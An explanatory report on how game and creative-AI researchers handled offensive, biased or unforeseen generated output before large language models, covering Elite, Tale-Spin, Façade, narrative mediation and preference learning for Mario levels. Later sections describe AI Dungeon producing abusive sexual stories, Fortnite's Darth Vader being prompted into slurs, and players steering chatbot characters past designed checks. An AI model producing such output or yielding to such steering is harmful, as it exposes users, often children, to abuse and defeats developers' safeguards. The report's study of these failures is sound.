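# How creative AI and game AI researchers handled harmful output before large language models

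## What generators were like before large language models, and what counted as failure

A generator is a program that produces many different outputs from rules, data or a learned model. From the 1970s onward, researchers and hobbyists built generators that made game levels, stories, jokes, poems and tweets. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came much later. They are trained on vast amounts of human writing and produce text piece by piece.

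A generator's generative space is everything it could produce, which is usually far too much for its author to read. Some of it may be insulting, prejudiced, or nothing like what the author had in mind. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend and avoid harm, now deals with this problem on a much larger scale. People who built earlier generators had already faced smaller versions of it, and some had found ways to handle it.

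### Elite and the rude planet

David Braben and Ian Bell wrote the space-trading game *Elite* as students at Cambridge, and Acornsoft published it in 1984. They had about 22 kilobytes of memory, enough for perhaps a dozen hand-made places, so the program generates almost all of its places instead of storing them. It scrambles three seed numbers by a fixed procedure and derives each star system's name and properties from the result. One set of seeds gives all 2,048 systems, 256 in each of eight galaxies, as *How the system seeds are twisted to produce entire galaxies of stars* explains. An earlier version had two to the power of 48 galaxies, or about 281 trillion, according to Edge's *Elite*.

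The names were random too. In GameSpot's *Q&A*, Braben recalled that they threw away an entire galaxy because the word "arse" turned up in it. The method of generation probably explains why they didn't just change the name. There was no list of names to edit, and an exception for one planet would have taken up memory. Braben remembered that the game filled the machine exactly, according to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *How Elite Influenced Starfield and 40 Years of Space Games*.

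It is less certain how thoroughly the makers checked the names. *Feminism and procedural content generation* (Phillips, Smith and colleagues, 2016) says they "hand-curated" the universe to keep out offensive names. Braben told GameSpot about the discarded galaxy but not how they found the word. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Braben On Star Citizen, Elite 2 Bugs & Rude Planet Names*, a reader's question included the phrase "by hand", and Braben answered without disputing it. However, according to Francis Spufford's book *Backroom Boys*, quoted in Ranthe's forum post *In Search Of... "Planet Arse"?*, Braben and Bell left seven galaxies unchecked and a player found a Planet Arse in one of them. Ranthe could not find it in the planet list of a remake. Braben's own word supports the story of the discarded galaxy, but not a complete check of all eight. Such a check would have been feasible, since a patient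 person can read 2,048 names in an afternoon, but few later generators were small enough for that.

### Four communities

Procedural content generation (PCG) means making game content, such as levels, characters, rules or text, by algorithm instead of by hand. Game developers used it for decades before academics organised around it. When *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2011) surveyed one branch of the subject, the field's mailing list, workshop and task force within the engineering society IEEE were all recent, and there was no textbook. Cameron Browne's Ludi, a typical research system of the time, invented board games by evolving sets of rules and having a program play them.

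Computational creativity researchers build and evaluate programs whose work people would call creative if a person had done it. The field has had its own conference since 2010 (Pease and Jordanous, 2018, *Report on the Eighth International Conference on Computational Creativity*). One such program is Michael Cook's ANGELINA, which picks a story from *The Guardian*, gathers images and music to suit it, and assembles a small platform game around them.

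Interactive narrative researchers have worked for decades on stories that change depending on what the player does. One of their main conferences, on interactive digital storytelling, was held for the eighth time in 2015. The best-known system is the interactive drama *Façade*.

The Twitter bot makers ran accounts that posted generated text automatically. They were mostly hobbyists, and many would not have called themselves programmers. *Tracery* (Compton, Kybartas and Mateas, 2015) presented a free tool for writing such text, and the game designer George Buckenham built a website, Cheap Bots Done Quick, that let anyone attach a Tracery script to a Twitter account. By the time of the paper, the site's users had made at least 135 bots, including one for orcish insults and one for fussy cocktails. These groups overlapped. The 2017 computational creativity conference, for example, hosted a tutorial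 on building Twitter bots and a workshop on social justice.

### Four ways of generating

The simplest method is to fill in a template or, more generally, to expand a grammar, which is a set of symbols with a list of possible replacements for each. Here is a grammar with three rules, adapted from an example in the Tracery paper:

- MOOD: joyful, morose, alert, sleepy, pensive
- ANIMAL: panda, ocelot, meerkat, platypus
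- TALE: "This is the story of the MOOD ANIMAL", "Nobody believed the MOOD ANIMAL"

The program begins with TALE, picks one of its two sentences, and replaces each symbol with a random choice from that symbol's list. There are 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 possible outputs. The original example has five rules. Its pet can be a puppy (1 way), a kitty with a mood (5 ways) or an animal with a mood and a colour (5 × 5 × 4 = 100 ways), which makes 106 ways in total. There are two opening phrases, so the example has 2 × 106 = 212 possible outputs. Real grammars soon become too large to count this way. One that Compton and colleagues wrote to imitate a podcast had about fifty symbols, each with many replacements.

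In score-based search, the author instead writes an evaluation function, which gives any candidate a number for how good it is. An evolutionary algorithm, the most common kind of search in this work, keeps a population of candidates, scores them all, replaces the worst with randomly altered copies of the best, and repeats. Togelius and two other colleagues used this method to make racing tracks, each represented as a list of numbers describing a closed curve. They trained a neural network to imitate a particular player, then scored each track by having the network drive on it and measuring how far the car got, how much its progress varied, and how its top speed compared with its average. This produced tracks suited to that player. This kind of search doesn't guarantee a result, and it may run for days without finding anything good enough.

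Constraint solving guarantees that any output meets the requirements its author has stated. The author writes down what must be true of the output, and a general-purpose solver looks for something that satisfies every requirement. Adam Smith and Michael Mateas described the rules of small games this way, so that a designer could ask for a game that a player can win, or one that a player can win without shooting anyone. Adam Smith, Andersen and colleagues later used constraints to guarantee that a generated puzzle has a solution. The difficulty for the author is working out how to write the requirements down. Gillian Smith (2014), in *Understanding Procedural Content Generation*, identifies debugging many interlocking constraints as a main drawback of the approach.

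Planning is the classic method for generating stories. The author lists the possible actions, what each requires, and what each changes. For example, a thief must be in the tower to steal the crown, and she needs the key to get into the tower. Given a starting situation and a desired ending, the planner searches for a chain of actions that leads from one to the other. The plot is coherent because each step makes the next one possible. But somebody must first describe the whole story world in a form the planner can use, which Compton and colleagues thought left authors too little time for the pleasures of writing.

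In most of these systems, a person had written the rules, the scoring function or the constraints, so when something went wrong, the author could often find the line responsible. In 2017, *Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning (PCGML)*, by Summerville, Snodgrass and colleagues, still described training a model on existing game content to generate more as a "nascent idea".

### Three kinds of trouble

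Offensive output insults or shocks by itself, like a swear word on a star map.

Biased output is harder to spot because each item may look fine alone. If a generator makes 95 of every 100 blacksmiths male, no single blacksmith is objectionable, and only someone who looks at a large sample will notice the bias. It may come from the data or from a rule someone wrote without much thought, so Phillips and colleagues want designers to examine the politics of generators themselves.

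Generators also produced output that their authors did not foresee or could not steer. Surprise was often the goal, and Compton and colleagues count unintended juxtapositions among the great pleasures of generated text. Surprise became a problem when it was unwelcome and the author had no good way to control the program.

A single output can belong to more than one of these categories. Suppose someone replaces the four animals in the small grammar with four nationalities. The grammar still produces 40 sentences, but eight of them now describe a character who represents a whole nationality as sleepy. No word in the grammar is rude, so a blocklist (a list of words or phrases that output may not contain) would let all eight through. The grammar's author may never have thought of the combination.

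### What PCG researchers meant by failure

Mainstream PCG researchers worried instead about levels that nobody could finish. Togelius and colleagues divide game content into necessary and optional, though which content is necessary depends on the game. Necessary content is whatever a player has to get through to make progress, such as a dungeon on the only road forward, and it must always work. Optional content is whatever a player can avoid, such as a weapon she can drop or a building she can leave, so a generator may sometimes get it wrong. In the shooter *Borderlands* (2009), many of the random weapons are useless, and sorting through them is part of the fun.

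In the survey, Togelius and colleagues use "catastrophic failure" to mean a player meeting unplayable content, which they report as one of the games industry's main arguments against PCG. They suggest designing games in which everything is optional, or in which an occasional bad piece of content does no harm. Failing that, a developer can choose a way of representing content that rules out broken levels, which probably reduces variety, or have a program test each level by playing it through, which takes more computing time. The survey lists this problem among eight research challenges for the field, none of which concerns offensive or biased content.

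That is understandable, given the kinds of content being studied. Togelius and colleagues left stories out of the survey because there was so much work on them and most of it did not use search. That left mainly rules, puzzles, tracks, maps and weapons, and a racing track, for example, is unlikely to offend anyone. Summerville and colleagues also kept to content that affects play, and they treated the need for playability as the main difference between games and most other things a computer might generate. *The Quest for Content* (2023), another survey, still gives the usual measures as solvability, playability, fairness and diversity, where diversity means only that players do not keep receiving similar content.

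But the distinction between necessary and optional content doesn't work well for offensive output, because a player who can drop a useless gun after a few seconds can't avoid an insulting name they have already read. Braben and Bell discarded a whole galaxy from *Elite* to remove a planet called Arse, even though no player would have needed to visit it, which made it optional by the 2011 definition.

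### Inner and outer regulation

The most useful vocabulary for this comes from computational creativity. In *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, Veale (2024), who builds bots himself, distinguishes inner from outer regulation. Inner regulation builds limits into the generation process so that unwanted output cannot arise. Outer regulation checks finished output before the audience sees it. In the grammar of nationalities, deleting "sleepy" from the list of moods is inner regulation, while keeping the word but rejecting any finished sentence that pairs it with a nationality is outer regulation. Braben and Bell used outer regulation, relying on human readers to filter the output.

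Deleting "sleepy" is certain to work, but it also removes the word from every harmless sentence, and it helps only against the problem the author thought of. A check on finished sentences can consider how the words combine, but only if it can recognise what is wrong with the combination. Neither method is plainly better, and Veale observes that most makers, human or machine, use a mixture of the two.

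This report compares earlier methods with two techniques from the era of large language models. In one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and developers use those judgements to train a second model to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. The developers then adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

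Red teaming means trying to make a system fail, before or after release, in order to fix it. With a chatbot, this usually involves writing prompts to draw out abuse, dangerous instructions or other output the developers want to prevent.

RLHF works inside the model, but it is weaker than inner regulation in the strict sense. Veale points out that RLHF makes offensive output much less likely, although the model can still produce it and a cleverly written prompt can elicit it.

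### How to judge influence

In *Galactic Arms Race*, a research game that Togelius and colleagues describe, the program bred new weapons from the ones that players fired most often. It used a score learned from human behaviour to steer a generator, much as RLHF does. This likeness alone does not show that anyone working on RLHF had heard of the game. People with similar problems and tools often arrive at similar answers, and the game's developers and RLHF researchers may both have borrowed from an older source.

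PCG has its own example of similar work arising independently. Two publications on evolving game rules appeared in 2008, one by Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber and the other Browne's doctoral thesis. According to a survey by Togelius and colleagues, neither project drew on the other or on an earlier paper about evolving board games. If that could happen within one small field, it could also happen between game research and alignment research. There is better evidence of influence for the papers that followed, since most of them cited the earlier work, according to the same survey.

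The classification of each case below therefore depends on citation. A case is *documented descent* if later alignment work cites the earlier idea, *parallel* if later work resembles the idea without citing it, and *no uptake* if later work has no counterpart. Researchers also pick up ideas from talks, games and conversations that they never cite, so *parallel* means only that no citation has turned up, and some of these cases may be undocumented borrowing.

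## Keeping a story under control when players can type anything: Façade and AI Dungeon

Somebody has to describe the story world before a story planner can work, and gaps in that description produce strange stories. James Meehan ran into this problem at Yale in 1975 and 1976, when he wrote Tale-Spin, the first major story generator, for his doctorate. Tale-Spin simulated a few talking animals, gave one of them a problem such as hunger or thirst, and planned how each animal could get what it wanted. It contained no ready-made plots. Whenever something became true in the simulated world, the program worked out the consequences. For example, a thirsty ant would know it was thirsty, want not to be, and plan a trip to the river.

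In one early story from Meehan's program, Henry Ant goes to the river, slips, falls in and drowns while his good friend Bill Bird sits on the bank. Wardrip-Fruin, in *Reading Digital Literature*, explains that the program had no rule to make characters notice when someone arrived, so Bill did not know Henry was there. Another version of the story ends with the words "Gravity drowned." Meehan had represented falling as gravity moving Henry into the river, and a separate rule put anyone who moves a thing in the same place as the thing. That rule works for somebody carrying a basket, but here it put gravity in the river too, where it drowned because it had no legs, wings or friends to get it out.

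The best-known of these stories never ends. Joe Bear wants honey and asks Irving Bird where to find some. Irving won't tell him, so Joe offers him a worm in exchange. Joe doesn't know where to find a worm either, so he asks Irving, who again refuses, and Joe again offers him a worm. Meehan fixed the loop by making the program record each character's failed goals so that it would not set them again.

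Meehan called these "mis-spun tales" and pinned them up in the corridors, according to his account in Wardrip-Fruin (2006), *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin*. They became more famous than anything the finished program produced, and some critics judged Tale-Spin by them. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.6*, points out that this was unfair because they came from an unfinished version. Meehan had also translated them into English by hand. The finished program's stories made sense and were rather dull. The mis-spun tales are therefore evidence about what happens during development. Most of their rules were reasonable, and the absurdity came from a missing rule or from two rules that nobody had tried together.

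A missing rule can also make a story violent. In a comment under Wardrip-Fruin's post, Michael Mateas described a later program, Meta-Aqua, which used a rebuilt Tale-Spin to tell stories about a suburban family. Police officers in these stories could beat people to get information, but no rule required the officers to believe that the victim had it. In one run, the police came looking for drugs that no one in the house knew about, and they beat up every member of the family in turn.

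An author can fix each of these once it appears, but Natalie Dehn thought there was a more basic problem. Tale-Spin simulates a world, and in *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (1981) she proposed a program that would instead pursue an author's goals. *Narrative Planning* (2014) cites her for the view that generating a story must include satisfying its human author's intentions. In his comment, Mateas likewise said that characters who each pursue private goals rarely produce a story, and that later systems therefore also modelled what the author knows and wants. Interactive stories used a drama manager for this, a program that chooses events during play to keep the story on a course its author wants.

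### How Façade reads a sentence

In 2005, Mateas and Andrew Stern released *Façade*, which has a drama manager. The player is a guest at Grace and Trip's apartment and within minutes is caught up in the collapse of their marriage. The player can walk around, pick things up, and type anything to either of them.

Letting players type anything was unusual. According to Mateas (2004), in *Games and Natural Language Understanding*, commercial designers avoided typed language "like the plague". They remembered how often the old text adventures had failed to understand their players, and they knew that solving the general problem of understanding language requires human-level AI. Most games instead gave the player a menu of things to say.

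Mateas and Stern didn't solve the general problem either. Their rules mostly ignore what a sentence means and classify it by what it does socially, such as praising, agreeing or flirting. These categories are called discourse acts. *Natural Language Understanding in Façade* lists 24 of them, including a catch-all for anything the rules fail to recognise. By the time of *Demonstration* (2005), there were about 30. The rules have to map everything a player could type to one or more of these acts.

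Suppose the player types "Hello Grace". One rule finds the word "hello" anywhere in the text and records a greeting. A second finds "Grace" and records that the text mentions her. A third combines the two records into the discourse act *greet Grace*. To make the program recognise "what's up" as a greeting too, Mateas and Stern only had to add another rule like the first.

Most sentences are harder to interpret, so the rules run in tiers. The first tier picks out generally useful words, such as forms of "is", insults and curses. The next finds idioms and deletes them to keep later rules from misinterpreting their individual words, such as "chance" in "fat chance", which is a way of disagreeing. Another tier cancels adjacent negatives, so the program treats "you are not bad" as "you are good". Rules for single keywords and for combinations come last. To build the idiom tier, Mateas and Stern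 went through about 9,000 phrases from published collections and kept about 1,000. They wrote roughly 800 rules in all, which their software expanded into about 6,800 simpler ones. A desktop computer of the time could run all of them in under a third of a second.

In the second phase, another set of rules decides how Grace and Trip respond to the act, based on what is going on at that moment. Praise for the furniture gets a different response when Grace is complaining about her decorating than when Trip is mixing drinks. The program also keeps scores, such as one for which of the two the player seems to be siding with, and the player's acts raise or lower them.

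### How the drama manager picks the next scene

The story units are called beats, a theatre term for the smallest unit of dramatic action. In a typical beat, Trip offers drinks or the couple argue about a holiday photograph. Mateas and Stern (2003) describe a drama manager that picks beats from "a large pool" and puts them in order. The finished game has 27 beats, and a player sees about 15 of them in one visit. Each beat contains dozens of short exchanges that the program can reorder or interrupt. The game has about 2,500 of these exchanges in total.

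When a beat ends, the drama manager goes through roughly these steps:

1. It discards the beats whose preconditions do not hold. The couple can't return to an argument they have not started.
2. It keeps only the beats with the highest priority among those left.
3. It scores each remaining beat by how closely its effect on the tension between the couple would match a curve that Mateas and Stern drew in advance. The curve rises towards a crisis, as in a conventional play.
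4. It draws one at random, with better-scoring beats more likely to come up.

The player's typing changes what Grace and Trip say next. It also changes the scores and the record of what has happened, which affect which beats are available later. But the player can't add anything to the story, because actors recorded every line in advance and every playthrough is an arrangement of those recordings.

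### Misunderstandings and rude guests

Mateas and Stern estimated that *Façade* misunderstood the player about 30 percent of the time. That is a high failure rate for a program that depends on conversation, but it was partly deliberate. The rules for interpreting the player's text matched loosely, so they often detected an act the player hadn't performed. Stricter rules would have missed more of the player's real acts, and the characters would have had to keep saying some version of "huh?". Mateas and Stern preferred false matches because a character who makes something out of a clumsy sentence is more interesting than one who is always confused.

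They could get away with this because of the setting. Grace and Trip are self-absorbed and in the middle of a fight, so when one of them takes a remark the wrong way, it may look like characterisation. Researchers who compared players' recollections with the program's records of the same conversations found that players often explained failures this way and never noticed that anything had broken. Players noticed more failures when a character repeated back a detail the program had only partly recognised than when the character replied vaguely.

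One of Façade's discourse acts covers vulgar or socially inappropriate language. The program detects it with the same sort of rules it uses for everything else, and Grace and Trip react as hosts might, with shock or offense. If the player goes too far, Trip shows them to the door and the game ends. The program treats the obscenity as an event in the story and displays no message about breaking a rule.

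The loose matching causes trouble here too. Players discovered that saying "melon" gets them thrown out, presumably because a rule lists it as slang for breasts. It became a running joke, and people recorded themselves arriving at the apartment, saying "melon" and leaving. Mateas and Stern had expected players to try to break the program with ludicrous sentences, but they decided not to defend against it and wrote the rules for people who were playing along.

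That was a reasonable decision, though it would be reckless for a chatbot. The worst a hostile player can get out of *Façade* is the wrong recording, because Grace can only say lines that her actor recorded. This is inner regulation at its strictest, so the program's poor understanding of language does no harm beyond spoiling a scene. It also took a lot of work to make. By their own account, Mateas and Stern were completing a three-year collaboration in 2003, two years before the release, and the finished one-act play lasts about 20 minutes.

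### Narrative mediation, or why the gun jams

People had to write all of *Façade*'s beats by hand. In 2003, Mark Riedl, C. J. Saretto and R. Michael Young described narrative mediation, a way for a planner to do some of that kind of work. They used it in Mimesis, a system that connects story-planning software to a 3D game. *Towards an Architecture for Intelligent Control of Narrative*, by Young and Riedl, describes Mimesis and dates from the same period.

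The planner first produces one complete story, including what the player should do in it. For example, in a story about a bank robbery, the player is Sam, a night guard with a gun. The bank's owner comes in at night, picks up a vault key from his office, unlocks the vault and takes the gold. Sam realises what is happening and shoots him before he can escape. The player isn't told this plan and may do something else.

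The system works out which actions matter from how the steps of the plot depend on one another. A later step may need a condition that an earlier step, or the opening situation, made true. In the robbery, the key is in the office at the start and must still be there when the owner comes to collect it. If the player does something in between that makes the condition false, the system treats that action as an exception. The player can do anything else, because it won't disrupt the plot.

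There are two ways to handle an exception. The first is *accommodation*, which lets the action happen and plans a new story from that point to the same ending. The second is *intervention*, which quietly replaces the action with a similar one that does no damage. The robbery needs both:

| What the player does | Condition it destroys | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the key from the office | The key is in the office | Accommodates: the owner has to get the key from Sam |
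| Opens the vault early | The vault is locked | Accommodates: the owner walks straight in |
| Shoots the owner before the theft | The owner is alive | Intervenes: the gun jams, or the shot misses |

In the third row, the same shot that fails at ten o'clock has to succeed at midnight, because the story requires the owner to be dead at the end. Banning the shot entirely would ruin the story, and so would allowing it at any time. The system can distinguish the two cases because it tracks which later steps still require him to be alive.

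The system works out its responses before play begins. It produces an alternative story for every possible exception, then looks for exceptions to that story, and so on, building a branching tree. Interventions keep the tree from growing forever. They are also the only option when no new plan can reach the ending, which often happens when the player destroys an object or kills a character essential to the plot.

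Intervention depends on the player not noticing it. A player will probably put one jammed gun down to bad luck, but will start to suspect the author after four. Keeping intervention hidden fits the field's goal, which *Interactive Narrative* (Riedl and Bulitko, 2013) describes as immersing users so that they believe they are an integral part of an unfolding story. Riedl, *Façade* co-author Stern and colleagues later generalised the drama manager into an "experience manager" for education and training as well as entertainment. A pupil in a training exercise might reasonably object to secret interference more than a player would.

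Mediation protects only the plot, though, which leaves a large gap in preventing harm. The system would let Sam scream abuse at the bank's owner all night, because doing so undoes no condition that a later step needs. It would also block a decent act, such as talking the owner out of the robbery, if that act made the ending impossible. An author who wanted to keep abuse out would have to write that into the plan's conditions or leave abuse out of the list of actions available to the player, and the second option is much harder when players can type their own words.

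### AI Dungeon removes the author

In December 2019 Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, released the text adventure *AI Dungeon 2*. Like *Façade*, it let players type anything, but the two games had almost nothing else in common. *AI Dungeon 2* ran on GPT-2, a large language model from OpenAI, which Walton had trained further on text adventures by amateur writers. In 2020 his company, Latitude, gave paying players a version based on the much more capable GPT-3.

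In AI Dungeon, the player typed an action, the program added it to the story so far, and the model continued the text. There were no beats, no list of acts and no plan. If the player wrote that Sam shot the bank's owner, the owner probably died, and if the player wrote that Sam turned into a heron and flew off with the gold, that happened too. Players could undo a passage, ask for another, edit the model's text, or pin facts to keep them in the model's input. These tools helped players get the story they wanted, and there was no author whose intentions for the story the program had to protect.

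Obscene input was a much more serious problem in *AI Dungeon* than in *Façade* because the player's words become part of the text that the model continues, and a model given sexual text is likely to produce more of it. In *Façade*, the player's words select a recording and are then discarded.

In spring 2021, OpenAI found through a new monitoring system that some players were using AI Dungeon to generate stories about sexual encounters with children. It told Latitude to act at once, as Tom Simonite reported in *Wired* that May. At the end of April, Latitude switched on an automatic filter without telling players first. It also said its staff would review flagged material, including stories players had never published.

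Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting off the filter. It had apparently reacted to the age without establishing what was eight years old, the same kind of mistake that the older *Façade* made with "melon." The consequences were much worse in *AI Dungeon*. A false alarm in *Façade* gets a player thrown out of an imaginary apartment, whereas one in *AI Dungeon* implied that the player was writing about child abuse and might lead a stranger to read their private fiction to check.

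Many players were furious, as much because their stories were being read as because of the filter. Some had used the game to write about their own lives. At about the same time, a security researcher found a flaw that exposed players' stories and used it to examine 188,000 adventures from four days in April. About 31 percent contained words that suggested sexually explicit material. Most of that material did not involve children, but the figure gives an idea of how much people had written assuming nobody would look.

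OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Wired* that content moderation decisions are sometimes difficult but that this one was not. Latitude said it had zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors and would still allow other adult material, including consensual sex, violence and swearing. It admitted that launching the filter unannounced had surprised players and its own volunteer moderators. Some players left for a rival, NovelAI, which launched that summer and advertised encrypted stories.

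In August 2021 Latitude stopped reviewing unpublished single-player stories and stopped punishing players for what was in them. Instead, it would try to build "walls" that kept the model from generating the forbidden material. Restricting the program rather than judging the player was closer to what Mateas and Stern had done, but Latitude could not offer their guarantee, because a wall around a language model is still a classifier or a piece of training, and either can fail. Leaving private stories unread also gives the company less chance of learning where its walls fail.

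People played *AI Dungeon* because they could do almost anything, including turn into a heron. A drama manager with 27 beats, like the one in *Façade*, would have prevented the scandal, but it would also have removed that freedom. Mateas and Stern spent years on what *Façade* could say, and had little need to care what players typed. Latitude got an almost unlimited range of output in a few months, and then had to police both what players typed and what the program wrote.

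### Darth Vader learns to swear

Game companies have since tried to restore the author's control. On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, a shooter very popular with children. Players who recruited Vader could speak to him aloud. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. Jones's family had agreed to the use of his voice.

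Within hours, players were sharing recordings of Vader swearing and using slurs. In one popular clip, he repeats a streamer's obscenity back to her while scolding her for it. Epic said it released a fix within 30 minutes of the problem appearing.

Like Trip in *Façade*, Vader in the clip disapproves of bad language, and a writer presumably wanted both characters to. When a rule detects an obscenity, *Façade* selects a recording of Trip disapproving, so his response can't repeat the obscenity. Vader's response is new text, generated by a model whose input includes the player's words, and quoting somebody is a natural way to scold them. An instruction to stay in character did not prevent this, because scolding a player was in character.

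Developers mostly control these characters in three ways. Writers describe in prose who the character is, how it talks, what it knows and what it won't discuss. Filters check what the player says, what the model produces, or both. Ordinary game code limits what the character can do, regardless of what it says. In June 2025, Epic showed a tool for *Fortnite*'s community to make such characters, starting with a written personality and a choice of voice. Ubisoft's writers supply backgrounds and personalities for the characters in *Teammates*, an experimental shooter shown in November 2025 in which the player gives orders to a squad by voice.

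The third control is the nearest to a drama manager, and it works only if the model does not decide whether the player has earned an outcome. *Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese martial arts game released internationally in November 2025, rewards players for befriending its chatbot characters through conversation. Players soon found shortcuts, such as repeatedly turning the end of a character's last reply into a question until the character talked itself into being satisfied. The designers had written the outcomes, as Mateas and Stern had, but whether a player had earned one depended on the conversation, which players could steer.

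In *Façade*, a player can fool the rules that read a sentence, but the program checks the preconditions for a beat against its own record, and typing that the argument has already happened does not change that record. A modern game could do the same by using a model for the dialogue and ordinary code for the state of the story. This would make it much harder for players to talk their way through the game, but it would not prevent swearing.

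### Did alignment research use any of this?

Interactive narrative researchers have carried the drama manager over to language models. In *Drama Llama*, a system from 2025, an author writes story events and describes in plain English when each should happen. A language model judges when those conditions are met and generates the dialogue. The events are storylets, a category of story units that includes *Façade*'s beats. But this is storytelling research, intended to give authors control over a plot.

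In work on steering language models for safety, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT cites neither *Façade* nor narrative mediation. InstructGPT is the OpenAI model that established RLHF as the standard way to make a language model follow instructions. The closest counterpart to *Façade* is probably NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that Nvidia released in 2023 for controlling chatbots. It matches what a user types to a short standard description, such as *express greeting*, and then follows the developer's script for that case. These two steps are very nearly *Façade*'s two phases, with a language model in place of the 800 rules. The NeMo Guardrails paper connects the toolkit to earlier software for managing dialogue in chatbots, and no citation of *Façade* has turned up.

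The two designs are probably similar because they draw on the same research tradition. Mateas and Stern say that they treated language understanding as a problem of dialogue management, and they cite research systems from the 1990s that helped people plan and carry out tasks. Nvidia's engineers drew on later work in that tradition. Neither design appears to derive from the other, so on this evidence the verdict for drama management is *parallel*.

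Narrative mediation has a looser counterpart in shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018 for programs that learn by trial and error. A shield checks a program's chosen actions and replaces any that would break a stated safety rule, much as mediation replaces a shot with a miss. Shielding came from research on proving software correct, and it restrains the program, whereas mediation restrains the human. A chatbot that secretly swapped a user's request for a harmless one would be deceiving them, which is much harder to excuse outside a story. Intervention is therefore also a *parallel*, but a weaker one. Accommodation, which lets people do the unexpected thing and replans everything else around them, has *no uptake* in work on steering language models.

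Game researchers did little to publicize the methods they had. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (Melhart, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) describes AI ethics in game research as "a fairly under-researched area" and uses *Façade* as an example of a game that adapts to its player's emotions. Mateas and Stern had written about typed language as a problem of drama. Someone looking in 2021 for ways to stop a text game producing abuse would have had little reason to read a paper on a drama about a failing marriage, even though one of *Façade*'s discourse acts dealt with that problem.

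## Learning what players prefer: Super Mario levels and Picbreeder

*Façade*'s drama manager scored each beat against a tension curve that Mateas and Stern had drawn themselves. Other game researchers wanted the score to come from players. They asked people to choose between pairs of generated items, then fitted a model to those choices so that it could score items nobody had judged. This method is called preference learning, and RLHF also relies on it.

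### Which level was more fun?

In *Modeling Player Experience in Super Mario Bros* (2009), Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis used a free imitation of Nintendo's game that generates a new level for every play. They varied four settings: how many gaps the level had, how wide the gaps were, how evenly they were spread, and whether the player had to reverse direction. Each setting could be low or high, which gave 16 kinds of level and 120 possible pairs.

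Each volunteer played a pair of levels over the internet, then the same pair in the opposite order. After each pair, they said which level was more fun, which was more challenging and which was more frustrating, and they could answer "equally" or "neither". By the time of the paper, 181 people had taken part. The analysis used the first 120, who had played 480 games in total.

The model could use 40 measurements. Some described the level, but most described how the person had played it, such as how often they jumped, how they died and how long they stood still. A selection procedure picked a few useful measurements for each feeling. The model was a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Pedersen and colleagues chose such a simple model so that they could read the weights and see what it had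 learned.

Pedersen and colleagues found, unsurprisingly, that players who often stood still and kept falling into gaps were frustrated. Fun correlated most closely with how often the player kicked a turtle shell, which can bounce off walls and knock out enemies in a long, unplanned chain. The researchers noted that, as far as they knew, no established theory of fun accounted for this.

In *Modeling player experience for content creation* (2010), the same three researchers replaced the single neuron with networks of several layers. Slides from the IT University of Copenhagen list 240 players for this version. In *Towards Automatic Personalized Content Generation for Platform Games*, Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius (2010) then refitted the networks to data from 327 players. They describe this as more than twice as many players as before, so the figure of 240 may be wrong. The table gives the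 percentage of choices that each version predicted correctly. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

| Feeling | Single neuron, 2009 | Layered network, 2010 | Layered network, 327 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun | 69.18 | 74.21 | 69.66 |
| Challenge | 77.77 | 79.37 | 74.66 |
| Frustration | 88.66 | 91.33 | 89.33 |

Accuracy fell a little with more players, so the earlier figures were probably somewhat too high. Fun was always the hardest to predict, though it is what most designers would want to increase.

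### Choosing a level for one player

A generator can set a level's gaps and turns, but not how often a player will kick a turtle shell. The 2009 model could not reliably predict fun from the gaps and turns alone, so Shaker and colleagues made sure their networks took all four level settings as inputs, alongside measurements of how the person played.

Their program recorded how someone played one level, on the assumption that they would play the next in much the same way. It then tried about 12,000 combinations of the four settings, used the network to predict how fun each would be, and built the level with the highest prediction. This took almost no time, so the next level could be ready when the player finished the current one.

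The researchers tested it mostly on two programs that play Mario. One ran at full speed, jumping and shooting constantly, while the other walked and jumped when necessary. Predicted fun averaged about 69 percent for the first and 81 percent for the second, which played more like the people in the data. The researchers did not claim that the programs had fun.

Four people also played 12 levels each, and their average predicted fun ranged from about 81 to 94 percent. But the same model that made these predictions also chose the levels, so the numbers show only that the search found levels the model rated highly. As an independent check, Shaker and colleagues asked those four people and six others whether they preferred the first adapted level to a random one. Six of the ten did. If all ten had picked at random, six or more would have picked the adapted level about 38 percent of the time. The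 researchers call their results suggestive, which seems right.

### Turning choices into scores

The usual way to get scores from choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r(A) and r(B) be the model's scores for two items. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other in the same way.

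To fit the model, a program compares these probabilities with what people chose. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picks A and about 1.31 if they pick B. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

In the Mario studies, Pedersen and colleagues instead used an evolutionary algorithm to find weights whose scores ranked the levels as players had. They explained that the neuron had no target output for each level, so there was no smooth measure of error for the standard training method to reduce. The Bradley–Terry formula supplies such a measure. Lacking one hardly matters for a neuron with three to five inputs, but evolving the weights of a very large network is much harder than training it in the standard way.

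### Rankings against ratings

Yannakakis and Martínez (2015) argue in *Ratings are Overrated!* that asking players to rate each level out of five, though simpler, produces worse data than asking them to rank levels. Two people may find a device equally easy to use, yet one calls it "very easy" and the other "extremely easy", and averaging their answers treats the difference in wording as a real difference in ease. The steps on the scale may not be equal either, since some people hardly ever use the ends. Ratings also drift during a session. In one comparison that they cite, the same participants gave both ratings and rankings, and the ratings were less consistent and more affected by order.

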